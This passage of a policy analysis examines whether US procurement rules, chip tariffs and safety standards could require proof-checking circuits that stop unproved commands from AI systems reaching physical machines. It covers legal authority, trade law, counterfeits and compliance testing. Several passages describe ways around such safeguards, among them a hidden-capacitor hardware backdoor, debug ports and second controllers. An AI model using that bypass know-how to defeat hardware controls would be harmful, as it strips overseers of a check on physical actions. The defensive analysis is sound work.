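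They imagine, for example, a rule requiring strong memory safety in cars, smart thermostats and other machines that act on the physical world, if shipped after 2034. They also mention purchasing requirements and tax incentives as ways to speed adoption. Schoemaker (2024), in *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, similarly proposes using federal purchasing rules to enforce AI standards, drawing on experience with cybersecurity.

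A supporter of extending the trade tools could add that Section 5949 already contains much of what a proof-checking rule would need. It covers chips several suppliers away from the final product, makes contractors pass the duty down to their suppliers, and gave companies five years' notice. A proof-checking rule could use the same contracts and certificates, though its deadline would probably have to be much later. Watson and colleagues expect memory safety to take until about 2037 to become nearly universal in new security-critical systems, even though some memory-safe products are already in use.

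The argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems can do physical harm through machines whose cheap controllers obey unchecked commands.
2. The market won't supply the check, because manufacturers would pay for it and other people would get much of the benefit.
3. Purchasing rules and tariffs already affect these chips and their suppliers.
4. A rule that can ask who made a chip can also ask what the chip contains.
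5. The government should therefore extend these rules to require proof-checking circuitry.

Critics would say that a rule about who makes a chip can't easily become a rule about what the chip contains, because the second kind needs a legal basis, a technical standard and a test. Watson and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say there is no widely accepted, technology-neutral way to state memory-safety requirements, and that buyers need one so that different products can compete.

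A requirement for "proof-checking circuitry" would have the same fault, because it names the solution. A neutral version would bar any unproved program from controlling the motor, wherever the checker is located.

### Rewarding certified chips

An alternative to a compulsory rule is to leave ordinary chips on sale and make certified ones more attractive.

In its 2024 comments on Section 5949, the Semiconductor Industry Association suggested standards for chips as an alternative to detailed records of their origin. The standards could cover trust and operational security, and companies would certify their own products. Another option was for independent assessors to check companies against government criteria, as they do for cloud services under the federal programme FedRAMP. A supplier could then show its trade secrets to an assessor instead of to a customer that might also be a competitor.

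The association offered these ideas as ways to comply with an origin rule. A chip standard could also require a proof checker, but the association didn't suggest that, and its comments on cost show why its members might resist such a requirement. It says that changing a chip's manufacturing process and requalifying the chip can cost from $100,000 to $10 million, and that finding new sources for complex products can take three to four years. If the change cost $10 million, a company that expected to sell a million one-dollar microcontrollers to federal contractors would spend $10 per chip, so it would do better to give up the sales.

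A reward could be legal protection instead of a lower price or a tariff waiver. Box Commons' *Comment on FAR Semiconductor Prohibition (Case 2023-008)* proposes stronger legal protection for contractors that voluntarily let a third party verify where their AI hardware came from. An agency could offer similar protection to a pump maker that uses certified controllers.

Governments can also pay for development. The Semiconductor Industry Association wants a public fund to help chip designers move production away from factories covered by the ban, and a similar fund could help them add proof checkers. Britain has already helped fund CHERI, a processor technology that enforces memory safety. The UK government's *CHERI technology for cyber security* (2025) reports that CHERI received over £80 million of public money and £200 million from industry. The government also commissioned *CHERI adoption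 and diffusion research* (2024) to find out how to encourage chipmakers to use the technology.

In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, published by the think tank IFP, Ammann and Dalrymple recommend publicly backed research on hardware that can verify how people use AI chips. Their design adds a processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to the chip. They argue that this verification could let the United States export AI chips more widely. For an advanced chipmaker, access to more foreign customers might be worth more than any federal contract. It would matter much less to a company that makes pump controllers, which it can usually export already.

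Put as premises and a conclusion, the case for rewards is:

1. Companies can give up federal sales or pay a tariff if a requirement costs them too much.
2. A compulsory proof checker would cost many of them more than those sales are worth.
3. Rewards would attract the companies that can add the circuit most cheaply, without cutting off the supply of other chips.
4. Certified chips would make people safer even while uncertified chips remained on sale.
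5. The government should therefore reward certified chips without requiring them.

Someone worried mainly about terrorism would deny that partial adoption makes people safer. In Tegmark and Omohundro's example, the attacker needs only one drone and could choose one whose controller doesn't check proofs. But a hospital that buys certified infusion pumps is protected against a hacker who sends them dangerous commands, even if other hospitals don't buy them. Rewards therefore work better for protecting equipment whose owner wants it to be safe.

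### Writing a separate safety standard

One can support proof-checking hardware and still think a campaign against Chinese chips is the wrong way to introduce it. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves advocate a global industry standard. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* calls for open-source mechanisms that every country can inspect, protected against tampering even by governments, so that rival states can trust them. Neither source discusses Section 5949 or the chip tariff, but both aims would be harder to achieve if the hardware arrived as part of an American trade dispute. Beijing would have little reason to adopt a standard that left Chinese companies under the same ban and duties.

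The Semiconductor Industry Association urges Washington to develop any standards with the European Union and other partners, because separate national rules could split the supply chain and make companies meet several sets of requirements. It points out that the EU's chip law already calls for common standards for "trusted and secure chips". Gundermann argues that tariffs would make excess capacity harder to solve, so they may not achieve even their existing purpose.

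Another difficulty is that a proof checker added by SMIC could itself contain the back door that the FAR Council fears, so it would not remove the reason for the ban.

This gives the following argument:

1. The existing measures aim to reduce tampering by Chinese manufacturers and dependence on them.
2. A manufacturer's identity or location doesn't show whether its chips check proofs.
3. A safety requirement should apply to trusted manufacturers too, and Chinese companies should be able to meet it.
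4. An origin rule can't include such a requirement without undermining its own purpose.
5. The government should therefore write a separate safety standard that applies to every manufacturer.

Supporters of extending the trade tools would argue that origin and function tests can belong in one rule. The connected-vehicle rule already uses both, and a buyer who relies on a proof checker has good reason to care who made it. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip, and a rarely used instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. The defences they propose include protecting the manufacturing process and keeping a record of where the chip goes afterwards.

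That is a good reply for an American agency choosing equipment for an Army base, since the agency might want both a trusted factory and a proof checker. It doesn't help create a global standard, because Chinese companies would have to be able to meet one.

### Leaving chip functions to manufacturers

Many opponents of the Chip Security Act object to the government dictating what goes inside a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* focuses on a provision of the Senate bill that would require two departments to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips work. The Center fears this could lead to kill switches, which might endanger lives if they stopped chips in health care or critical infrastructure equipment that had no proper fallback.

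A proof-checking gate resembles a kill switch more than a location check does, because it is designed to refuse commands. It would also go into the kind of equipment the Center worries about, such as hospital pumps and power converters.

Opponents also worry about losing foreign customers. ITI, a technology trade association, warned in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers could advertise their products as free of American tracking. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify a chip's location, but argues that a government mandate would make buyers suspect American control. The Semiconductor Industry Association has raised a similar concern about trust, according to NBC News.

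A proof checker wouldn't have to report a pump's location to anyone, so foreign buyers would have less reason to fear surveillance, though they might worry more about who held the checker's keys.

Governments can also use such powers to remove safeguards. In April 2026, EFF, a digital rights group, objected to draft federal purchasing rules that would bar contractors' AI systems from refusing requests because of the company's own policies. Those rules cover software, but chip requirements could carry a similar risk, since an agency that can require a controller to refuse unproved commands might later require it to accept certain commands without proof.

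The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, answers the security objections by saying that location verification needs no kill switches, back doors or new hardware. Many GPUs can already produce an attestation, a signed statement about their own identity or state, and the fund says a software update could add location to the attestation system. FDD Action (2026) also backs mandatory location checks in a coalition letter.

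These replies are much less useful for proof checking. A checker has to be able to stop the machine, and the cheapest microcontrollers don't have enough memory to run a checker. Someone could support the Chip Security Act for the fund's reasons and still oppose a proof-checking mandate.

The case against any mandate, in outline:

1. A mechanism that can block a machine's commands can fail or fall into the wrong hands.
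2. Foreign buyers will distrust a mechanism that the American government requires, and many can buy Chinese chips instead.
3. If a safety feature is worth its cost, customers will demand it and companies will provide it voluntarily.
4. Governments should therefore leave the functions of chips to manufacturers and their customers.

Watson and colleagues' account of market failure contradicts the claim that companies will provide worthwhile features voluntarily. If a hacked pump floods a neighbourhood, most of the people who suffer had no say in which controller the pump maker bought. The CHERI Alliance's *Building a Safer Digital Future* makes a related comparison with electrical and mechanical safety, which governments already regulate. Even so, a mandate might not work, because a badly designed one could cost more than the accidents it prevented.

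### Where the views part

The four views disagree about values, especially how far a government should control private products. They also make different assumptions about four practical matters:

1. Legal power. Extending the trade tools works only if officials can require a circuit under existing law or Congress gives them that power. Rewards need only the power to prefer certified products or reduce their duties. Supporters of a separate standard expect the present laws to be a poor basis for anything except exclusion.

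2. Detection of compliance. The Semiconductor Industry Association considers contractors' certificates highly effective because false ones carry severe penalties. That assumes that the person signing knows the truth. Both a requirement and a reward would fail if buyers and customs officers couldn't distinguish a working proof checker from a false claim or a defective circuit.

3. The record of built-in functions. Opponents of a mandate expect it to add costs, create security weaknesses and drive away foreign customers. Supporters of location checks think that careful design can avoid most of this. Earlier mandates can show how often such fears came true, and whether the required functions did their job.

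4. Market weight. The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the government a small consumer of chips compared with the commercial market. If federal orders and import duties affect too few sales, chipmakers can ignore a requirement or decline a reward. Supporters of extending the tools are counting on companies to change whole product lines instead of making a special version for the government.

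## Whether present law could require a circuit and not just exclude a supplier

Congress could require proof-checking hardware in federal purchases by rewriting one definition in Section 5949, but officials probably couldn't do so without Congress. Section 232 gives the president more room than Section 301 does to impose such a requirement on imports. Neither of these two import laws covers a chip made and sold in the United States.

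### Redrafting Section 5949

The ban depends on what counts as a covered semiconductor. The U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, which reproduces the statute, defines it as a chip, or a product containing one, "designed, produced, or provided by" a listed company. Simply replacing the company names with "lacking an approved proof checker" would ban almost all electronics, because diodes and memory chips don't have proof checkers either. A usable version would have to be narrower, for example:

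> A covered semiconductor is a programmable chip that directly controls a motor, valve, heater or other physical device, unless an approved checker stops unproved programs from running on it.

This definition covers the pump's microcontroller whether it comes from Shanghai or Dresden, and leaves out the diodes. It also lets the manufacturer put the checker elsewhere in the machine. Much of Section 5949 would still work:

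| Part of Section 5949 | Effect of the new definition |
|---|---|
| Seller's certificate | Works; the seller certifies that it supplies no covered chips |
| Flow-down to suppliers | Works unchanged |
| Extra prohibition for critical systems | Works; an agency couldn't buy a control station for drones that lack checkers |
| Exemption for existing equipment | Works, but leaves old machines unprotected |
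| Agency waivers | Work, but nearly every purchase would need one at first |
| List of companies | Has no purpose |
| Security findings | Need replacing with technical approval |
| Chip designers' duty to tell customers | Fails, because it applies only to designers that buy from certain listed companies |
| Safe harbour | Fails as written |

Waivers would undermine a requirement for proof-checking hardware, because an agency head could easily find that no compliant product is available when nobody sells one. The agency head must also find that the waiver won't compromise critical national security interests, which would be harder to justify if Congress had just declared unguarded controllers a danger.

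The security findings are about foreign governments. The intelligence and FBI officials who advise on them can help trace ownership but have no particular role in testing circuits. Congress would have to choose a technical agency to approve checkers and decide how a chipmaker could appeal a refusal.

The safe harbour protects companies that report banned chips in their products. It makes sense when a supplier may have concealed a chip's origin, but under the new definition every pump maker would already know that its controllers lacked checkers. To get protection for a pump it assembled itself, a company would have to try to "identify and remove" chips that had no replacement. A safe harbour would be more useful later, for companies that find that an approved checker doesn't work, and Congress would need to write one for that purpose.

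Congress might also want to change who pays for mistakes. The statute makes contractors responsible for replacing covered chips and doesn't let them charge the government for the work. Companies can tolerate that risk when they can swap an SMIC chip for an equivalent from another factory, but it could deter them from being the first to use a new kind of controller.

### What officials could do without Congress

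The FAR Council couldn't adopt the new definition by regulation, because the present one comes from the statute. A new certificate about proof checkers would need approval from the head of federal procurement policy unless Congress required it. The Council notes that the certificate about listed companies doesn't need that approval, because Congress specifically required it.

The parts of Section 5949 on traceability and supply-chain risk come closer to requiring a particular function, and they direct the Commerce Department to refine microelectronics standards. Officials could argue that a controller that executes any command has a security weakness. But these provisions only authorise officials to assess, plan and recommend. Both of the section's prohibitions depend on the list of companies.

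The 2018 supply chain law that the Defense Department used against Anthropic wouldn't help much either, because it targets one supplier at a time. An agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer must first jointly determine that there is a significant supply-chain risk. The law also expires at the end of 2033.

A single agency has more freedom to specify what it buys. The Army could ask for pumps whose controllers reject unproved programs, but it would have to show that it needed the feature, because federal competition law limits unnecessary restrictions on bidders. This would be the simplest legal route today, but the Army would probably have to pay someone to develop the controller first.

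A president might try to use the general law on federal purchasing to impose the requirement on every agency. President Biden used that law to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in Atlanta found that he had probably exceeded his authority. A condition on the goods an agency buys is much closer to ordinary purchasing than a condition on workers' health. But a company could still argue that a president needs a clearer law to redesign the microcontroller market.

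Section 5949 also covers small purchases and commercial goods only if officials make separate findings. Congress can make a purchasing law apply without those findings by mentioning the statutes that normally exempt such purchases, or by including criminal or civil penalties, but Section 5949 does neither.

The FAR Council argues that exempting small purchases from the existing ban would leave out many contracts that might include prohibited chips. A finding on proof checkers would be harder to justify, because the head of procurement policy would have to conclude that the government was better off refusing ordinary off-the-shelf controllers even though no others were on sale. An official might reasonably wait until there were approved chips to buy, unless Congress had already made the decision.

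### Section 301 and the foreign practice

USTR can use Section 301 only to "obtain the elimination" of an unfair foreign practice, and requiring proof checkers would not end China's effort to dominate the chip industry.

The law is more flexible about methods. It allows "duties or other import restrictions", which could include a ban on Chinese controllers without checkers. Extending the ban to German controllers would be harder to justify. USTR may act against a product or industry "on a non-discriminatory basis", which arguably covers them, but the clause on duties and import restrictions refers to goods from the country under investigation. A supporter would also have to explain how restricting German chips would change Chinese policy.

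USTR could instead open a separate Section 301 case, arguing that a country acts unreasonably if it lets companies export dangerous controllers without proof checkers. Its forced labour investigation offers an analogy, because there it treated China's failure to ban imports made with forced labour as grounds for a tariff. But the United States bans such imports itself, while it has no rule requiring proof checkers, so it would be hard for USTR to call China unreasonable for not having one. The case would be more plausible if Congress first required proof checkers domestically.

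### Section 232 and technical conditions

Under Section 232, the president can "adjust the imports" of a product if the Commerce Department finds that those imports threaten national security because of their quantity or the "circumstances" in which they arrive. The White House's January 2026 proclamation on chip tariffs, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, reports such a finding for semiconductors in general. Commerce could therefore start from that finding for legacy chips, even though the resulting tariff covers only some advanced ones.

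That tariff already depends on what a chip can do and how the buyer will use it. Livingston's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to chips that meet technical performance thresholds, and to products containing them. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) describes the targets as products not intended for use in the United States. The proclamation lets Commerce decide whether importers need to certify the end use.

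The president can also use measures other than tariffs. *US introduces 15% tariffs and minimum prices for polysilicon imports* (Casey, 2026) reports that Trump set minimum import prices in August as well as a tariff. In 1976, the Supreme Court allowed a president to use Section 232 to charge licence fees.

A tariff on microcontrollers that exempted certified models would look a lot like existing measures, but it would be hard to show that the exemption addressed the security threat. The threat Commerce found is dependence on foreign factories. According to the proclamation, the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of those it needs. Exempting certified chips from Shanghai would leave that dependence in place, whereas the present exemptions are meant to strengthen American industry.

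Commerce would do better to make a new finding based on the "circumstances" of the imports. The proclamation mentions chips in power grids, pacemakers and the systems that move control rods in nuclear reactors. Commerce could find that foreign controllers in such equipment are dangerous if they execute unchecked commands.

An importer would reply that an American controller without a checker is just as dangerous, so the danger doesn't come from importing. Commerce could say that foreign factories add a risk of tampering, but that argument is about where a chip is made, not whether it has a checker. A court might accept the finding anyway, because Section 232 leaves much to the president's judgement, but the finding would be stronger if American chips had to meet the same requirement.

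Section 232 is also becoming more important for chip tariffs. 안 (2026), in *[美 과잉생산 관세]반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져…부담은 비(非)232조 품목으로*, reports that USTR's November proposal on excess manufacturing capacity excludes semiconductors because Section 232 already covers them. If the final version keeps that exclusion, the microcontrollers from Shanghai and Dresden would avoid the extra duty the proposal seemed likely to bring.

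### The emergency tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, lets the president "regulate" the importation of foreign property during a declared emergency. Trump used it in 2025 to impose tariffs on most imports, but the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that the power to regulate importation does not include the power to impose tariffs.

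The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that when Congress lets a president impose one, it says so clearly. The Court could find no federal law in which the power to regulate something included the power to tax it. The government argued that the law must allow tariffs because it allows a complete import ban, which is harsher. The majority disagreed, saying that taxing imports is a different kind of power from banning them.

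The same reasoning could defeat an official's claim that the power to exclude a supplier must include the lesser power to set a condition on its chips. Excluding a company is also arguably a different power from designing a circuit.

The ruling is more encouraging for Section 232. The Court contrasted Section 232 with the emergency law because Section 232 mentions duties and lets the president take whatever action "he deems necessary" to adjust imports. But the Court also described its 1976 decision on licence fees as limited and declined to extend it.

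The emergency law might still be useful. The Court did not decide what else a president could do under it, and the law expressly mentions preventing and prohibiting imports, so a president might find it easier to ban foreign controllers that lack checkers than to tax them. The connected-vehicle rule already relies on this law to ban foreign products. But the president would have to declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that came at least substantially from abroad, and that would be difficult to argue when American chips lack the same safety feature.

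Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that this doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress when officials claim a power of extraordinary breadth or economic and political importance. The other three thought ordinary methods of interpretation were enough, so the doctrine was not part of the Court's binding decision.

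The doctrine could still be an obstacle to a proof-checking requirement. Chief Justice Roberts thought it telling that no president had used the emergency law for tariffs in about fifty years. Using a trade law to require a safety circuit in ordinary controllers would also be new.

Cost also affects whether a requirement raises a major question. Roberts's earlier examples range from a power-plant rule with billions of dollars in compliance costs to the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. Changing every imported controller would probably cost far more than the $1.86 billion estimated for Section 5949. A condition in a single agency's contract for pumps would be much less likely to raise a major question.

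### The broadcast flag

An older case directly concerns a function that a regulator wanted inside a device. In 2003, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered that digital television receivers made from July 2005 recognise a "broadcast flag", a code in a television signal that would stop the receiver from redistributing the programme. Film companies and broadcasters wanted the flag because they feared that people would share programmes over the internet. Libraries and consumer groups challenged the order in court.

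In *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2005), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order eight weeks before the deadline. The FCC had cited no law that specifically allowed the order and relied on its general authority over communication by wire and radio, which includes the equipment involved. The judges said this authority covered a television only while it was receiving a broadcast, and the flag took effect afterwards. They also rejected the idea that an agency may act wherever Congress hasn't forbidden it to.

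Officials who tried to use Section 5949 to require a proof checker would face much the same objection. Congress gave them authority over chips from certain companies, not over what those chips do. The FCC had a stronger case because it regulates communications, while neither the FAR Council nor USTR has a general mandate to regulate machine safety.

The court compared the order with two laws that did let the FCC regulate the design of equipment. A 1982 law let the FCC require home electronics to withstand radio interference, and a 1962 law let it require televisions to receive every broadcast frequency "adequately". The first draft of the 1962 law would have let the FCC set minimum performance standards for all televisions, but Congress removed that power after critics said it was too broad.

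The FCC later used the 1962 law to push manufacturers towards better reception than existing technology could provide, and in 1980 the same court stopped it. If Congress merely told a regulator to require "adequate" protection against dangerous commands, a chipmaker could likewise argue that the regulator had no power to demand a proof-checking circuit that didn't exist yet. Congress would need to say that it wanted companies to develop one.

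The FCC had a similar problem with its rules on how television companies encode their programmes. According to Courthouse News, a court struck down those rules because the FCC had extended a 1992 law that covered only cable systems.

At a U.S. Senate hearing after the broadcast flag ruling, lawmakers discussed whether to give the FCC the authority it lacked, but Congress never granted it. The Chip Security Act would avoid this problem for location checks by telling Commerce to require them.

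Congress has already given regulators authority over the safety of some machines. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can set standards for a car's brakes and steering, and the Food and Drug Administration reviews the cybersecurity of many medical devices. Either agency would have a better legal argument for requiring proof checks in its own field than Commerce would have for requiring them through a tariff. Its rule could also cover products wherever their chips were made. But no regulator has such authority over every machine that contains a microcontroller.

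### Trade agreements

A requirement could be valid under US law and still break international trade rules. The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade covers compulsory product standards. Countries may adopt such standards for purposes including safety and national security, but they must treat imports and domestic goods alike and not restrict trade more than necessary. They should use suitable international standards where these exist and, where appropriate, specify a product's performance rather than its design.

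A function requirement has an advantage here because it can apply equally to American, German and Chinese chips. Foreign governments would probably focus on whether it was necessary. For a pump with a fixed speed limit, they could say that a simple limiter gives the same protection at lower cost. The United States could answer that a limiter can't check a complicated new program, though this answer is stronger for a drone or a DNA synthesiser than for the pump. A rule that let manufacturers choose between proofs and other effective safeguards would be easier to defend, but it would no longer guarantee the proof-checking that Tegmark and Omohundro want.

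China hasn't joined the separate WTO agreement on government purchasing, so it can't use that agreement to challenge Section 5949. The European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have joined, and could object if a proof-checking requirement unnecessarily shut out their companies. The agreement has an exception for purchases that are indispensable for national security. That exception would easily cover a missile controller, but a European supplier might dispute its use for an office thermostat.

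Tariffs are harder to reconcile with WTO rules. The United States has promised other WTO members zero duties on most chips. A 25 per cent tariff would break that promise for uncertified models, even if it exempted certified models from every country. The government would have to rely on the security exception in the main WTO agreement on goods, which allows a country to take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests.

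American governments have long argued that these words leave the decision to each country. A government knows more about threats to its power grid than a trade panel does, and may not be able to reveal its evidence. Critics reply that a country could then excuse any tariff by citing security. Since 2019, WTO panels have sided with the critics on the main point, ruling that they can check whether the exception's conditions, such as war or another emergency in international relations, exist. In 2022, panels rejected the American security defence for tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to a WTO body that no longer had enough members to hear cases, so the rulings did not become binding.

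These agreements would not give an American court grounds to strike down a statute, because federal statutes take precedence over them. Presidents have also been willing to ignore trade agreements. The Supreme Court noted that Trump's emergency tariffs applied regardless of existing ones. But other governments could retaliate or copy the requirement. Beijing might demand that imported American controllers contain a checker it has chosen, with keys that a Chinese agency controls. Since neither government trusts the other's keys, a company selling the same microcontroller in both countries would then have to meet both sets of requirements.

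## Whether a buyer or customs officer could tell which chips comply

Buyers can rarely tell from examining a chip where it was made, so origin rules depend on paperwork. A proof checker would be easier to verify, because a tester could send the chip a bad proof and see whether the chip rejects it. But that test wouldn't show whether the checker controls everything that can move the machine, or whether the next shipment contains the same chip.

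### What companies know about their chips

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a sample of American companies a survey about legacy chips from Chinese-owned contract manufacturers. It received data from 97 companies that put chips in their products, in industries including cars, medical equipment and defence. Together they had nearly $3 trillion in annual revenue, and their products contained an estimated $111 billion worth of chips, more than a sixth of global chip sales in 2023.

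Forty-four per cent of the companies couldn't determine whether their products contained any of these chips. Another 38 per cent said some did, and 17 per cent could say none did. In a press release from BIS (2024), Alan Estevez, who then headed the bureau, called companies "shockingly unaware" of where their chips came from.

Products with confirmed or probable Chinese chips made up about two-thirds of sales, but those chips were only 2.8 per cent of all chips by number and 1.3 per cent by value. The share of sales is much higher because most products contain many chips. If 2.8 per cent of chips are Chinese and a product has 38 chips picked at random, the chance that at least one is Chinese is 1 − 0.972³⁸, or about 66 per cent. Manufacturers don't pick chips at random, but the calculation shows why an origin ban is hard to comply with. Of the 1,700 or so chips in each vehicle, fewer than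 fifty might be Chinese, and the carmaker would have to find them.

Section 5949 also requires companies to know which Chinese manufacturer made a chip. Companies could name the chip factory's owner for only 23 per cent of defence products with known or expected Chinese chips.

BIS doesn't report how many companies it contacted for the survey, so the response rate is unknown. Its instructions said that federal law required companies to answer, which should have discouraged them from ignoring it. Many of the answers were estimates, and three large companies accounted for 80 per cent of the Chinese chips that respondents identified. However, companies that knew their supply chains well reported roughly the same share of Chinese chips as those that didn't, so there is no sign that the less informed companies were missing a much larger number.

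The survey also doesn't measure how many products the federal ban in Section 5949 would affect. It covers chips from Hua Hong, a large Chinese manufacturer that the ban doesn't name. Because it focuses on contract manufacturers, it probably leaves out memory that CXMT and YMTC sell under their own brands.

BIS asked where chips came from, not what they could do. A pump maker may not know who made its microcontroller but still know a lot about how it behaves, because its own engineers wrote the software. It would know less about a controller inside a motor unit that it bought ready-made. Companies might therefore be better able to answer a survey about proof checkers than they were to answer BIS's, at least if they design their own electronics.

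### Why the paperwork is poor

BIS found that a finished chip often has no visible sign of which company made it. Many manufacturers buy chips through distributors. One respondent told BIS that its suppliers might consider details of their components proprietary and refuse to share them.

Trade associations gave similar explanations in their comments on Section 5949. In draft comments, the Coalition for Government Procurement (2024), which represents companies that sell commercial goods to the government, pointed out that a banned chip can be inside a product that is inside another product. One of its members said that many sellers of off-the-shelf goods can't make their suppliers certify anything, and that without certification these sellers can't make a "meaningful representation" to the government.

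Suppliers also have commercial reasons to withhold information about a chip's origins. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that a customer who learned which outside firm had designed a chip might hire away that firm's engineers and develop a replacement. The association argued that detailed origin records would give the government no more assurance than certificates, because contractors would have to rely on the same suppliers for both. This is a good argument about suppliers who lie, since they can falsify a record as easily as a certificate, but it is weaker for honest mistakes, which officials might notice by comparing records.

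The association suggested a standard online form that each supplier would complete once and renew every year, instead of answering dozens of customers separately. The same form could ask whether a controller has an approved proof checker, but it would only pass on the supplier's answer, without verifying it.

Box Commons, a group that wants independent checks on AI hardware, says federal audits and investigations have found equipment banned under Section 889, the telecommunications ban, in supply chains even though contractors had certified in good faith that they complied. It doesn't identify the cases, and it has an interest in the matter because it is developing its own verification standards.

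The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA, 2025) objected to taxing imported products for the chips inside them, saying that such a tax would be "complicated, impractical, and costly" for companies and customs officials.

### Counterfeits in the defence supply chain

The defence industry has long dealt with chips that don't match their labels. In a Commerce Department survey, 39 per cent of respondents had come across counterfeit electronics between 2005 and 2008, according to *Counterfeit Awareness* by ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspicious electronic parts.

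For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, used a fictitious company to buy sixteen military-grade parts online, and none was legitimate. Twelve were supposed to be rare parts or to have been made after the real manufacturer had stopped production. A laboratory used electron microscopes, X-rays and other methods to show that sellers had put false part numbers and logos on them. The investigators ordered the other four using part numbers they had made up, and sellers supplied parts anyway.

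GAO acknowledges that those sixteen purchases can't show how common counterfeits are. The investigators looked for parts that honest sellers would struggle to supply and chose from among the cheapest offers. Official reports aren't a reliable measure either. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) counts 526 reports from defence agencies and their contractors over five years, but Senate investigators had found about 1,800 suspected cases in 2009 and 2010 alone, before reporting was compulsory. The fall might reflect better purchasing, or it might reflect weak reporting, because the Defense Department didn't check whether its agencies were filing reports, and one large agency required much more evidence than the Navy did before filing.

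More recent figures on counterfeits are relevant to how to test for a proof checker. Akhoundov's *2025 Annual Report* counts 748 suspect or defective parts reported to ERAI in 2025. Of the suspected counterfeits, 24 per cent had passed an electrical test and 12 per cent had failed one. The rest presumably had no reported electrical result. The reports are voluntary and come mostly from distributors and laboratories. Akhoundov thinks the real share that would pass is higher, because people often don't report the tests that a part passed.

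A counterfeit can pass inspection because it may be a working chip with a false label. Someone could similarly mark an ordinary microcontroller with the part number of a certified one. It would run a pump normally and pass an ordinary electrical test. The missing proof checker would become obvious only when someone sent the chip a program it should reject.

### Challenging a chip with good and bad proofs

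For the pump with the 3,000 rpm limit, a basic test would need at least four combinations of program and proof:

| Program | Proof | Correct response | What a wrong response would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the motor within 3,000 rpm | Valid | Install it | The chip may refuse everything |
| The same program | Valid except for one altered line | Refuse it | The chip doesn't check every step |
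| Lets the motor reach 3,500 rpm | Valid proof of a 3,500 rpm limit | Refuse it | The chip doesn't compare the proof with its own specification |
| Lets the motor reach 3,500 rpm | Valid proof about the first program | Refuse it | The chip doesn't check which program the proof is about |

A laboratory would add many more bad proofs to the test. If a microcontroller took 1.25 milliseconds per proof, as estimated earlier, it would need about 22 hours to check 64 million, the number Cai and colleagues tried. That is practical for testing a new model but not for testing every chip.

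A tester who sees a chip refuse a bad proof learns something about that chip without trusting the designer, the distributor or the label. No such evidence exists for origin, so a function requirement would be easier to verify than an origin rule in this one respect.

Passing the test still wouldn't prove that the checker is correct. The 852-byte proof described earlier is one of 2⁶⁸¹⁶ possible strings of that length, so 64 million attempts cover almost none of them. Random changes are also unlikely to produce a carefully built forgery like the one that fooled the old Linux checker. Testing is good at finding a checker that is missing, switched off or badly broken. To rule out subtle faults, the chipmaker would need a proof that the checker itself is correct, as in *Keel*.

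### Asking the chip to identify itself

An attestation is quicker. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. The tester sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it along with its model number and a short digital fingerprint of its software. The tester checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records. Because the number is new each time, nobody can reuse an old answer.

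A pump maker could run this check on every controller on its production line, and the pump's owner could repeat it after each software update. The check would catch most ordinary chips with false labels, because they wouldn't have a valid key. It could also reveal that someone had replaced an approved checker with an older version.

But the signature shows only that something holding the key gave the answer. If a manufacturer puts a faulty checker in its chips, they can all still produce valid signatures, and a thief who copies the keys can make other devices appear genuine. A buyer who relies on attestation must therefore trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and describe its chips honestly, so it still matters who made the chip. A US agency that wouldn't trust SMIC to make a microcontroller would have little reason to accept SMIC's signature on one.

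A chip could also sign a statement about its origin. This would be harder to lose or alter than a paper certificate, but buyers and customs officers would still have to trust the manufacturer.

### Other routes to the motor

Suppose the Dresden microcontroller gets a proof checker and passes every test. A pump maker installs it on a board with a second, ordinary controller that can also turn the motor on, perhaps for maintenance. The pump can still exceed its speed limit even though the certified chip works correctly.

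Other ways around the check might include a debugging port, a recovery mode that loads unchecked software, or a manual override. Some are useful. Firefighters, for example, may need to run a pump when its electronics have failed. A regulator would have to decide which ones to allow. Testing the chip alone wouldn't reveal those elsewhere in the machine.

A laboratory would also have to test the complete pump. It could send forbidden commands through every connection and measure what the motor does, which would catch the routes to the motor that the testers knew about. To find the others, an engineer would have to examine the circuit diagrams and software and trace everything that can reach the motor's power supply.

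The designer could also prove that no signal within the chip reaches the motor-control output unless the gate is open. Researchers have already attached safety proofs to circuit designs. The proof would add work to design checking, which the Semiconductor Industry Association says can already take up to half the time needed to develop a chip. But one review could serve every customer who buys that model.

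The pump maker's wiring needs its own review, and so does each later design that changes it. Federal rules could therefore require two certificates, one for the microcontroller and one for the machine. Section 5949 doesn't have this problem, since wiring a chip differently doesn't change whether SMIC made it.

### Whether the next shipment is the same

A laboratory tests a few samples, but a factory may sell millions of chips under the same part number. The usual solution is to keep testing samples after approval. If inspectors pick 299 chips at random from a large shipment and all of them pass, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the shipment would fail the test. To be equally confident that fewer than 0.1 per cent would fail, they would need to test about 3,000 chips and have them all pass.

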